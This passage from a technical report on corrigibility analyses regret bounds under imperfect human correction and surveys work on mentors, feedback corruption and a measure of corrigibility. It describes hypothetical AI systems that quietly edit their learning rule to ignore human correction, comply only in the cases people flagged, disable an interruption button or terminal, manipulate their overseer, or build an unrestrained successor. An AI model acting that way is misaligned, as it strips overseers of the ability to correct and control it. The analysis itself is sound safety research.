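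Suppose room A has a surplus of 2 and room B a surplus of 8, so that U is about −0.25. A proxy that counts only room A is now a good one, because the next unit is worth 64 times as much there as in room B. The robot raises utility by moving units from room B to room A until both have a surplus of 5. Moving more units lowers utility, which returns to its starting value once the robot has moved 6 in total. If the robot moves one unit an hour and the supervisor checks every three hours, she catches it when utility is highest. If it moves three units an hour, it has moved 9 by her first check, leaving room B one unit short and U at about −2.

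Human reaction time limits how fast the robot may change the world, even though the robot obeys every instruction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder people's adjustments to the proxy, and they call this preservation of interactivity key to their solution. But their model gives the robot no action that could interfere with an update, so they don't derive this requirement or show how to meet it.

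### Regret bounds that leave out refusal

Much of the theory of learning from human feedback leaves unstated the assumption that correction always works. The usual set-up has K episodes. In each one, a program chooses a policy, carries it out, receives human feedback and uses that feedback to choose the next policy. A regret bound limits the total loss over all episodes, compared with following the best policy from the start.

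Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove such a bound for feedback that is partly false. After each episode, a person compares what the agent did with a fixed reference example and says which is better. An adversary sees the answer and may reverse it, up to C times in total. The program knows this limit but not which answers are false. Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average result in the worst fraction α of cases, so that α = 1 gives the ordinary average and a small α puts the emphasis on rare disasters. If the program knows how its actions affect the world, its total regret is at most of the order of

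(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is a lower limit on how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward. The expression leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and some smaller terms.

The first term is the regret from learning from honest but noisy answers. It grows with the square root of K, so quadrupling the number of episodes doubles it and halves its average per episode. The second term is the regret caused by false answers, and it grows in proportion to their number. With α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 false answers, Ni and Lai's program had a total regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose which answers to reverse. A version that gave every answer the same weight had about twice as much regret.

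*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that if the total imperfection in the feedback can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, any algorithm can face a case where its regret grows almost as fast. Its average loss may then not shrink towards zero, however long it learns.

These analyses treat bad information in detail but assume that the updates themselves always take place. Ni and Lai's adversary can give the program false information but cannot stop it from replacing the old policy with the new one. If the agent instead kept the policy it had after 1,000 episodes, and that policy lost 0.4 per episode, the remaining 5,000 episodes would add 2,000 to the regret. The loss would keep growing in proportion to K, because the square-root term depends on a policy that keeps improving.

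The set-up also removes the problem of locking doors, because every episode begins in the same known state. A robot that has locked itself in room A starts the next episode back at the hub, so a bad policy can ruin one episode but not later ones.

It is reasonable for these models to leave out the possibility that an agent refuses correction, because in the systems they describe, the policy is a set of numbers that a separate program overwrites. The agent's actions affect only the simulated world, not the memory that stores its policy. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that can act on its own learning process.

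### When the learning rule can change

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, object that regret guarantees assume a specified update rule and a specified set of hypotheses. A self-modifying agent can change both. It might make itself less sensitive to outside feedback, give corrective evidence less weight, or alter what it can represent so that the right hypothesis is excluded. The update procedure would still run, but without the effect that the proof relies on.

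A hypothetical learner takes in both task reward and human correction. Over time it edits its update rule so that the weight on correction shrinks towards zero, while the weight on task reward stays high. It looks competent from outside and may keep getting better at its main task, but the same amount of correction changes its behavior less and less. It could also treat a correction as a special case, complying in the situation people pointed out and behaving as before everywhere else.

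This objection applies directly to Ni and Lai's program, which already gives less weight to human answers about behaviour it has little information about, where a false answer could cause the most error. The bound holds because the program computes each weight by a fixed formula before it receives the answer. An agent that could rewrite the formula could set every weight to zero, then go on collecting answers and choosing policies without learning anything from people.

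It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have validated their classification of failures on deployed systems. They point to a related effect in ordinary neural networks, which can lose some of their ability to learn from new experience during long training. An agent might therefore become harder to correct without having any motive to resist.

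The objection limits what one can conclude from a best case, but a best case is still informative, especially when it shows that even perfect correction fails. In Turner's example, the agent must make an irreversible choice on its first move. The robot would face such a choice at the one-way hub if it could not wait there. If two possible goals rank the outcomes in opposite ways, then whatever the agent does, it incurs the greatest possible regret under one of them, even if the supervisor can install any policy she likes from the next step on. Neither a more cooperative agent nor a better radio would help her. She would have to settle the goal before the robot moves or give it a way to wait. Likewise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's supervisor cannot rely on obedience alone when the robot may do unlimited damage between updates.

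Positive results do not carry over in the same way to settings where correction can fail. A designer can use Ni and Lai's bound to work out how much harm false feedback does while updates get through, but not whether updates will keep getting through.

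## Regret with and without perfect correction

A robot that follows a faulty proxy into room A has a regret of 9 if the doors lock and 1.71 if they stay open, but these numbers depend on the scale of the reward. If the supervisor had written 10 instead of 1 for each step in the right room, the regrets would be 90 and 17.1, although neither her preferences nor the robot's behavior would change. This makes plain regret useless for measuring the worst case over many possible reward functions, since multiplying a reward function by a large enough number can make the regret arbitrarily large.

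### Proportional regret

Dividing the regret by the best attainable value gives relative regret, which has no units. Turner points out that relative regret still changes when one adds a constant to the reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the supervisor adds 1 to the reward of every state. The value of every policy rises by 10, so she ranks the policies as before. But the best value rises from 9 to 19, and the relative regret of staying in room A falls from 1 to 9/19, or about 0.47. If she instead subtracts 0.9 from the reward of every state, the best value is 0 and relative regret is undefined.

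His remedy is to divide by the distance between the best value and the worst:

proportional regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^min)

Here V^π, V* and V^min are the values of the given policy, the best policy and the worst policy, all measured from the same starting state under the same true reward. Adding a constant to the reward shifts all three values equally, so the shift cancels in both differences. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number, so it cancels in the ratio. If the best and worst values are equal, Turner sets proportional regret to 0, because no policy does worse than the best. For γ = 1, where the total reward can be infinite, he uses the average reward per step.

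Proportional regret at the hub is 1 for the robot locked in the wrong room, 1.71/9 = 0.19 for the robot that can walk out again, and 0.1 for the robot that waits one step for instructions.

This measure ignores the stakes as well as the units. It treats a true reward under which the best and worst policies differ by a penny the same as one under which they differ by a human life. A worst-case guarantee on this measure therefore limits the share of the attainable value that the supervisor can lose, but not how much that share matters to her.

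### Without correction, at least half

Suppose a policy has proportional regret x for some reward function R. Under the negated reward −R, every value changes sign, so the best policy becomes the worst and the worst becomes the best. The policy's proportional regret is now

(−V^min + V^π) / (−V^min + V*) = 1 − x

A policy that does well for R does correspondingly badly for −R. Turner uses this to derive what he calls a no-free-lunch theorem (F.243). The theorem covers an agent that cannot learn whether the true reward is R or a reversed version of it, −mR + b with m positive. A policy with proportional regret x under one of these rewards has proportional regret 1 − x under the other, so the agent's worst-case proportional regret is at least 1/2. The values of m and b don't matter because proportional regret ignores scale and added constants. The only other condition is that some policy is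 better than another under R.

His illustration has two states, and the supervisor wants the agent to be in one of them. With γ = 1, an agent that alternates between the states collects half of the attainable reward whichever state she wants, and no policy guarantees more.

Although the two goals at the hub are not exact opposites, since the hub is worth nothing under either, the same limit applies because any step the robot spends in one room is a step it doesn't spend in the other. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose a room and goes there, its expected proportional regret is 1/2 for both goals. If it waits at the hub forever, its regret is 1 for both.

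The theorem requires only slight uncertainty about the reward. Turner shows that its conditions hold whenever the agent has a meaningful choice and each state's reward could lie anywhere in the same interval. Even if designers know that every state is worth between 0.50 and 0.51, but nothing else about the rewards, they cannot write a policy with a worst-case proportional regret below 1/2. If they know for certain that room B is better than room A, no possible reward has an exact opposite and the theorem no longer applies, though worst-case regret may still be high for other reasons.

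The proof compares one fixed policy under two reward functions, R and −R, so it covers only agents whose behaviour cannot depend on the true reward. Correction makes behaviour depend on the true reward, because after t steps the supervisor installs an optimal policy for whichever of R and −R is true. The agent then no longer follows the same policy in both cases, as the proof requires.

### What a reversible mistake can cost

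Turner's main positive result, Proposition F.246, concerns an agent that follows any policy π for t steps and then switches to an optimal policy for the true reward. Suppose that wherever π has taken it by then, it can certainly get back to its starting state in k steps. Then, for every possible reward function,

proportional regret ≤ 1 − γ^(t+k)

To see why, write n for t + k, and imagine that the corrected agent first walks back to the start and only then begins to follow the optimal policy. It collects some discounted reward G in the first n steps and then has the best value V* ahead of it again, discounted by γⁿ. The real agent does at least as well, because it behaves optimally from the moment of correction. Its regret is therefore at most

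V* − (G + γⁿV*) = (1 − γⁿ)V* − G

Now imagine an agent that makes the same mistake forever. It follows π for t steps, walks back, and begins again. Its value is G + γⁿG + γ²ⁿG + …, which adds up to G/(1 − γⁿ). The worst policy can be no better than this, so the distance between the best and worst values is at least

V* − G/(1 − γⁿ)

The limit above on the regret is exactly 1 − γⁿ times this distance. The proof works because the agent could repeat any mistake it can undo, and an agent that repeated such a mistake forever would show how bad things can get in that environment.

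If we interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at each step, the bound is the chance that it ends before the agent has returned to the start with the right policy.

Turner uses a three-state example to show that the bound cannot be tightened in general. The start is worth 0 and the other two states are worth 0.5 and 1. The agent has to leave the start, and its first policy takes it to the state worth 0.5. The supervisor corrects it after one step, and it needs one more step to return to the start. With γ = 0.9, its path is worth 0.45 + 0 + 7.29 = 7.74, while the best path is worth 9. The worst policy alternates between the start and the state worth 0.5, and is worth about 2.37. The proportional regret is 1.26/6.63, which is 0.19, or 1 − 0.9². The bound is exact here because the agent's mistake is one round of the worst policy. The robot that enters the wrong room through open doors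 also reaches the bound, with a proportional regret of 0.19.

The guarantee weakens quickly as correction and return take longer:

| Steps until correction and return (t + k) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 68 | 0.999 | 0.495 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

When the theorem above applies, an agent that nobody can correct has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2, so a bound below 1/2 proves that correction lowers worst-case regret. The bound stays below 1/2 up to t + k = 68 at γ = 0.99, but only up to t + k = 6 at γ = 0.9. For larger t + k, the corrected agent may still do well, but the proposition no longer proves it.

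The supervisor's delay and the robot's distance from the start count equally toward the guaranteed limit on loss. To keep the loss below 10% at γ = 0.99, the two can total at most ten steps. If the supervisor needs seven steps to notice the mistake and respond, the robot must be within three steps of the start when she corrects it. Dividing time into finer steps does not improve the guarantee, because a robot that decides ten times as often needs a γ correspondingly closer to 1 to represent the same preferences.

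The robot's return from room A also has to be certain. If the door locks behind the robot 5% of the time, the proportional regret of entering A by mistake at γ = 0.9 is 0.95 × 0.19 + 0.05, or about 0.23. As γ approaches 1, the regret from the detour disappears and the total falls to 0.05, the regret from being locked in.

### Environments without dead ends

In a communicating environment, such as the hub with open doors, the agent can reach every state from every other. Turner proves that any policy in such an environment has zero proportional regret at γ = 1, provided the supervisor corrects the agent within some finite number of steps (Proposition F.248). Only the long-run average reward counts at γ = 1, and the best long-run average is the same from every state, since the agent can always travel to wherever the best policy would have started. In a finite environment, the probability of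 arriving within some fixed number of steps is at least some p > 0 from every state, and the agent can keep trying, so the probability that it never arrives is 0.

This guarantee is strong, but its standard is lenient, because a robot that spends a million steps in the wrong room before anyone corrects it has the same zero regret as one that goes straight to the right room.

Turner leaves the more useful version, for γ slightly below 1, as a conjecture. It states that for any positive ε, there is some γ below 1 at which the worst-case proportional regret is less than ε. If moves are deterministic, this already follows from Proposition F.246, because in an environment with N states the agent is never more than N − 1 steps from its start. When moves can fail, there may be no fixed k, but the same proof appears to work with γ^(t+k) replaced by its average over the possible return times. Suppose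 the door of room A opens on only one attempt in ten. If a robot enters A by mistake and its supervisor corrects it at once, its proportional regret is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

Real environments that communicate in this sense are harder to find. A factory robot that breaks a machine would have to be able to restore the factory to its exact previous state, including the money in its accounts. Defining states loosely enough that a replacement machine counts as the old one leaves the loss that the supervisor cares about out of the model.

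### When the first step decides

If the doors lock and the robot cannot wait, it must choose a room before its supervisor can correct it. Turner concludes from an example of this kind that every policy has the maximal worst-case regret for every γ above 0.

This is true of policies that always choose the same door, but a robot that tosses a fair coin has an expected proportional regret of 1/2 for either goal. A biased coin gives a higher expected regret for one of them. Even with a fair coin, the supervisor still ends up with everything or nothing, and randomizing helps less as the number of doors grows. With ten one-way doors and ten possible goals, choosing at random has an expected proportional regret of 0.9.

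With two doors, 1/2 is also the best the robot could guarantee if nobody could ever correct it. Perfect control from the second step onwards therefore does not improve the worst case.

A robot that waits at the hub for t steps and then goes to the right room has a proportional regret of 1 − γᵗ, the bound of Proposition F.246 with k = 0. Waiting therefore has lower proportional regret than tossing a coin if the correction comes within 6 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 68 steps at γ = 0.99.

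### Why Turner gives up the worst case

Some irreversible steps are worse than others, but worst-case regret doesn't always reflect the difference. For example, a robot might have to choose immediately and irreversibly between going left to a single storeroom and going right to a corridor from which it can reach any of ten others. If it goes right, the supervisor can tell it which of the ten she wants when it reaches the corridor. If she might want any of the eleven rooms, going left and going right both have a worst-case proportional regret of 1. A robot that minimises worst-case regret would toss a fair coin, and so go left half the time even though ten of the eleven possible goals are on the right.

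If all eleven rooms are equally likely, the average proportional regret is 10/11 for going left and 1/11 for going right, which agrees with common sense. Turner makes the same observation about his own example, where going one way intuitively destroys fewer options, although the worst case is equally bad either way.

Turner proves that requiring low average regret under every probability distribution over the possible rewards is exactly as strict as requiring low worst-case regret (Proposition F.250). One of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst reward function, or on one arbitrarily close to the worst, so the largest average regret equals the worst-case regret. He concludes that this requirement is too strict in environments with one-way doors, even with perfect corrigibility, and he moves away from minimising worst-case regret.

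The alternative is to average over one distribution of goals, as POWER does. Someone has to choose that distribution, but Turner shows that a small error in the choice does only limited harm. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state's POWER changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of goals. For a robot locked in room A, reducing the probability that the supervisor wants A from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers POWER by exactly 0.1, the most the bound allows.

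A robot that does well on average can still fail a supervisor whose goal is unlikely. If she wanted the single room on the left and the robot sensibly went right, she loses all the reward, and correcting the robot cannot recover any of it.

### Asking before the step

The supervisor in these examples speaks only after the robot has moved. If the robot could ask her which door to take before choosing one, the correction would come at t = 0 and there would be no regret. Several researchers have proved theorems about learning agents that can ask a person, called a mentor or advisor, for help before acting.

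In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy defines a "trap" as a state that, once entered, makes total regret grow at least in proportion to time. If there may be traps, no learning method can guarantee slower growth without further assumptions, even with finitely many possible environments, because an untried action might be the best one or might lead into a trap. Kosoy's agent has a special action that delegates the decision to an advisor, which is enough to prove a regret bound for finitely many environments, each with finitely many states.

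Being able to ask for help does not help an agent much unless it knows when to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable disaster. They prove that if the fraction of situations in which the agent asks shrinks to zero as T grows, then in the worst case its chance of disaster approaches 1, even though the mentor never causes one.

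The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't learn which is which from what the mentor does in other sections. With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong guess might carry at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster. An agent that guesses in nearly every section runs an average risk of about 1 in 80,000 per round, so its chance of getting through all million rounds without disaster is roughly 4 in a million.

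To avoid this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn from examples. They also assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption holds in the bad example too, where it limits how dangerous a wrong guess can be. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action and takes it if it has seen her do the same in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks her. As T grows, both the fraction of situations in which it asks and its additional risk of disaster, compared with the mentor's, go to zero.

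An agent that never does anything dangerous may also never do anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to reward in Markov decision processes where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would earn from the same initial state. Many earlier guarantees measure only how well an agent acts in the states it actually reaches. A robot locked in the wrong room would meet that standard because no other action there would be better, but Plaut and colleagues count the reward it keeps losing for as long as the mentor would have been in the right room.

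The proof splits the regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than she would in those states. The total is at most (T + 1) times a bound on the agent's additional risk over the whole run, where T is the number of steps. If that bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T, so the agent's average loss per step approaches zero. The rate at which it asks the mentor also approaches zero.

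Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions it takes to describe a situation. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is only barely slower than T for large n, and they suggest giving the agent a set of initial examples so that it does not have to learn everything by asking.

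### A pessimist with mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents an agent that maximises reward but hands control to a mentor when it becomes pessimistic. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

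Whenever its predicted value, as an average per step, falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action instead. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on, its value is at most

(1 − p) − Lp = 1 − (L + 1)p

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for a handover.

The agent fears novel events because its prior includes every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any event that has not happened yet, some of these environments behave exactly like the real one until it happens and then give a reward of −L forever, so the agent's experience cannot rule them out. If the event has a short description, these environments have enough weight to make the agent call on a mentor.

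Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never brings about that event before a mentor has done so. For example, if the mentors never lock themselves in a storeroom, and a short program can recognise that this has happened, the agent will never lock them in either. The required L doubles with each extra bit of K, so the guarantee covers simple catastrophes much more easily than complicated ones. It also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may pass up achievements that are beyond its mentors.

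The agent also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them. On all but a vanishing fraction of steps, it then does about as well as its best mentor or better. This comparison restarts at every step from the agent's current position, so under this comparison alone, entering a trap would not count as a continuing loss. The protection against traps comes from the separate result about new events.

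The mentors' share of actions can take a long time to vanish. Under the theorem's schedule, with γ = 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent is not computable, and they leave the question of whether one can balance safety and performance on real tasks to experiments.

### Whether the agent follows its mentor

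In all these models the agent hands over control because its program makes it do so:

| | What leads to a handover | Whose action takes effect | What the guarantee compares the agent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | The agent chooses to delegate | The advisor acts on the environment directly | The best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The agent has seen no similar situation in which the mentor took the action it proposes | The agent copies the mentor's action | The mentor, from the same starting state |
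| Ebtekar and Cohen | The predicted value is −1 or less, or a random trial begins | The mentor chooses the action | The best mentor, from the agent's present situation |

The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe never sees a reward. It only predicts and imitates its mentor, so it has no goal that would give it a reason to stop asking her. But it doesn't always follow her advice. It also asks at random in familiar situations to improve its predictions, then takes the action it had already chosen even if she recommends another. The proof still holds because she took that action in a similar situation before, which limits the loss.

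Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does have a goal. It plans as though no mentor will ever take over, so it has no direct reason to prevent a handover. However, Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took control of the original could be unable to stop the successor. The robot at the hub that sends out a helper with no radio receiver raises the same problem.

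These handovers give the mentor less control than perfect corrigibility does. She usually supplies one action at a time, and the agent or its program determines when. If the agent wrongly classes a situation as familiar, she may see the mistake coming, but the model gives her no way to intervene. Plaut and colleagues say that their method needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. A mentor who could also interrupt on her own initiative would not depend on that measure alone.

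Asking also requires somebody who knows the answer. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so if the mentor would have chosen the wrong door, the agent can choose it too and have no regret by their measure. According to their account of Kosoy's result, an agent can eventually do better than a mediocre advisor, as long as the advisor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. Neither result helps in a delayed specification game, where the supervisor learns the goal only later. If she receives the order for room B at step ten, a robot that has to choose a one-way door at step one gains nothing by asking her.

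## Correction that fails, comes late or reaches only some policies

Correction can fail for reasons unrelated to what the robot wants, such as a lost radio message, a flat battery or an absent supervisor. These failures are easier to analyse than a robot jamming its own radio, because their probability doesn't depend on what the robot does. Turner's Proposition F.246 limits proportional regret to 1 − γ^(t+k) if correction comes after t steps and the agent can return to its start in k more. The bounds below are this report's own derivations from that proposition. Each relaxes one condition and keeps the others. The examples use γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, which give a limit of 0.14 when correction is perfect.

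### One attempt or many

Suppose the supervisor has a single attempt, which works with probability q. If it works, Turner's limit applies. If it fails, the agent keeps its old policy, and its proportional regret can be anything up to 1. The expected proportional regret is therefore at most

q(1 − γ^(t+k)) + (1 − q) = 1 − qγ^(t+k)

With q = 0.9, this is 0.23. The loss in the hub example can equal the formula's maximum. If the robot enters the wrong room through an open door, the supervisor immediately sends her one message, which has a 0.9 chance of getting through. At γ = 0.9, the proportional regret is 0.19 if the message gets through and 1 if it doesn't, because the robot then never leaves the room. The expected proportional regret is therefore 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1, or 0.27.

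A test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses a similar single random draw. On its way to the goal, the agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends. But the agent can disable the square by pressing a button, so the chance that the interruption fails depends on whether the agent's objective leads it to do so.

A supervisor who can keep trying does much better. If she tries at step t and at every later step until she succeeds, and each attempt works with probability p regardless of the others, the correction comes j steps late with probability p(1 − p)^j. Averaging γ^(t+j+k) over all j gives the limit

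1 − γ^(t+k) · p/(1 − (1 − p)γ)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.21, whereas a single attempt with the same probability has a limit of 0.91. When attempts are repeated, failures only delay the correction, here by nine steps on average. The same holds for the interruption scheme in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where a supervisor who keeps pressing the button eventually succeeds.

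The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the agent can return within k steps no matter when the message arrives. If the agent moves one step farther away for every step it goes uncorrected, each step of delay counts twice and the limit rises to 0.27. The formula also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a broken radio mast stops every message, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

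### Losing the channel for good

Suppose that every message gets through while the channel exists, but each step has a 5% chance of permanently destroying the channel. The channel survives ten steps with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Using this as q gives a limit of 0.49, more than three times the limit for perfect correction. A 5% chance per step that a door permanently locks the robot in would have the same effect on the bound.

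The limit is so high because the risk of losing the channel applies at every step of the wait. Discounting alone reduces what the supervisor can still save by 1% per step, and adding this risk raises the reduction to about 6%, since 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. Sending the correction at step 1 instead of step 10 would lower the limit from 0.14 to 0.06 with a permanent channel, but from 0.49 to 0.11 with the fragile one.

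Retrying becomes less effective when the correction channel can disappear. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the channel has a 5% chance of disappearing before each one, the probability that correction ever succeeds approaches 0.66 as the number of attempts grows.

### A short list of policies

Some supervisors can only choose from a list of presets. Suppose that for every possible true reward, the best policy on the list has a proportional regret of at most ε when the agent follows it from the starting state. If the corrected agent first returns to the start, its proportional regret is at most

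(1 − γ^(t+k)) + εγ^(t+k) = 1 − γ^(t+k)(1 − ε)

The first term is Turner's limit, and the second is the loss from following an imperfect policy after t + k steps. With ε = 0.2, the total is 0.31. The same formula covers a supervisor who can install any policy but doesn't know exactly which is best, if her choice has a proportional regret of at most ε.

The list must also include a policy that gets the agent back from wherever it is when it is corrected. For example, if a supervisor wants her robot in room B, the policy "enter B from the hub, stay in either room" is optimal when the robot starts at the hub. But if she installs it when the robot is in room A, the robot stays in A forever, even with the door open. Turner's proof avoids this because it uses policies that are optimal from every state, and such a policy leaves A whenever leaving is worthwhile.

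### Delay and permanent loss

How these failures compare depends on how patient the supervisor is:

| What goes wrong | Limit at γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 |
| Correction comes ten steps later | 0.22 | 0 |
| Each attempt works with probability 0.1, with retries | 0.21 | 0 |
| The only attempt works with probability 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| The best available policy has proportional regret 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
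| The channel has a 5% chance per step of disappearing | 0.49 | 0.40 |

For a patient supervisor, permanent loss matters more than delay. With the fragile channel at γ = 0.99, halving the delay from ten steps to five lowers the limit from 0.49 to 0.30, while removing the 5% risk lowers it to 0.14. For an impatient supervisor with γ = 0.9, Turner's limit for t + k = 15 is 0.79 even with a reliable channel, so reliability guarantees her little unless the channel is also fast.

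Turner's guarantee of zero proportional regret in communicating environments at γ = 1 also weakens if the supervisor has only one attempt at correction, which succeeds with probability q. A corrected agent still has no regret, but where Turner's no-free-lunch theorem applies, an uncorrected agent has a worst-case proportional regret between 1/2 and 1. The worst-case expected proportional regret is therefore between (1 − q)/2 and 1 − q.

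At q = 0.9, this range is 0.05 to 0.1. In Turner's two-state environment, an agent that alternates between the states until someone corrects it gets the lower figure, and an agent that picks one state and stays there gets the higher. The lower limit of (1 − q)/2 also applies for γ below 1 and in environments with one-way doors, because it depends only on what happens when the correction fails. Repeated attempts at correction bring the regret at γ = 1 back to zero, even if each has a one in a thousand chance of working, provided nothing can destroy the channel.

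### The robot that waits in vain

These limits hold whatever the agent does before the correction. An agent that expects correction can prepare for it, but the preparation may be wasted if correction never comes. In the earlier example, the robot at the hub with locking doors gives probability 0.6 to the supervisor wanting room A and 0.4 to room B. If it enters A at once, it earns 60% of the attainable value on average. If it waits for a message that never comes, it earns nothing, whichever room the supervisor wanted.

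In the delayed specification games of Turner and colleagues, the message always arrives eventually, so the robot has no reason to give up waiting. Suppose instead that the message is due at step 10 and arrives only with probability q. At γ = 0.99, a robot that would wait forever does better than one that enters A immediately only if q is above 66%. Most of the danger in waiting comes from having no fallback if the message never arrives. If the robot enters A when it has heard nothing by step 10, waiting is better as long as q is above 16%.

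Planning is harder when the correction has no due date. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its radio works, and that a working radio has a 2% chance of delivering the correction at each step. Each step without a correction lowers the robot's confidence in the radio. The robot should keep waiting as long as the overall chance of receiving the correction at the next step is above about 1.5%, the same threshold as in the delayed game. After about 170 silent steps, its confidence in the radio drops below 76%, which puts the chance below that threshold, and the robot should enter A.

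This rule is optimal given what the robot knows, but the robot can still do badly by following it. If the radio was broken all along, the robot collects about 11% of the attainable value on average, compared with 60% if it had entered A at the start. More patience makes this worse. At γ = 1, waiting one more step loses no value and might bring the message, so the robot always has a reason to put off its decision and never decides if the radio is broken.

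### Corrigibility as a quantity

The limits above measure what a supervisor loses when her power of correction is incomplete. Turner also proposed a way to measure the power itself. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, he defines it for an AI's policy at time t, with a later time n as the deadline:

max I(π_human at time t ; π_AI at time n)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The calculation takes the AI's initial policy and the state of the world as given. A human follows one of the policies she can think of, the world runs until time n, and I measures how much her policy determines the AI's policy at that point. The result depends on the probability that she chooses each policy, so the definition takes the maximum over all possible sets of these probabilities. If her choice fully determines the AI's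 policy at time n and she can bring about m different AI policies, the score is log₂ m.

With open doors, the robot at the hub has twelve policies, so perfect corrigibility scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. An off switch scores at most 1 bit, because the supervisor can only keep the current policy or replace it with standing still. The robot that always goes to the room the supervisor named last scores 0, because its policy never changes. Turner makes the same point about an AI with a fixed policy of copying a human's movements, such as jumping left when the human does.

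Turner modelled the measure on empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani describe in *Empowerment* (2013) as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. Empowerment is the most information that can flow from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Turner replaces the agent's actions with the human's policy and the sensor readings with the AI's policy.

The deadline n lets the measure reflect slow correction. If the human can change only one bit of the AI's policy per turn, the score is low for an early deadline and higher for later ones. If the AI disables her before she can change anything, the score is 0. The score also depends on her abilities, because a more capable person can think of more ways to reprogram the AI.

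Turner illustrates the measure with a human and an AI who decide whether to paint a room red or blue. The walls start out blue. On the first turn only the AI's action counts, and after that both players' actions matter. The human can attempt to paint the room a colour, insist on a colour, or enter any new policy for the AI at a terminal. The AI has these options, among others:

- It can switch off the terminal. Its score is then minimal if it does this on the first turn.
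- It can force a colour, which also overrides any correction. An AI that always does this has a minimal score too.
- It can manipulate the human, which has an x% chance of setting the colour and cancelling her correction. The score falls as the AI manipulates her more.
- It can persuade her. This overrides an attempt to paint but not her insistence on a colour, so she still has policies that ignore it and the score does not fall.

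On any one turn, manipulation with x = 10 has the same effect on a correction as a radio that fails one time in ten. The score depends only on how well her choices get through, whatever causes the failures.

### What the score leaves out

The measure combines the number of available policies with the reliability of the channel, so it can rank channels wrongly. Suppose the robot is waiting at the hub with open doors, and its supervisor wants either room A or room B. One channel lets her choose reliably between three policies: wait at the hub, go to A and stay, or go to B and stay. Another gives her a single attempt to install any of the twelve policies, which works half the time. The unreliable channel scores higher, at 1.73 bits against 1.58, even though the reliable one offers both policies she might want. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the reliable channel's limit on proportional regret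 is 0.14, compared with 0.57 for the other.

A commenter on Turner's post raised a more general version of this problem. There might be 10³⁰ good policies for an AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Full control over which bad policy to install would then score about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for full control over the good ones. The commenter suggests giving more weight to changes the human might want, and treating a policy as less accessible the harder it is for her to find and switch to.

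Even a full score may be useless. For example, a robot locked in the wrong room still gets the full score of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, although none of its three policies will get it out.

*tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* considers what an AI would do if it tried to maximise its score. Letting people make important changes might prevent it from getting a high score later, so it would have a reason to start with changes that don't matter, such as changes to how it would react in situations that never arise. It could also exploit the maximum in the definition, which covers every way of choosing among the human's policies, even ways no real person would use. For example, it might offer to accept any instruction from people who first agree to be tortured forever.

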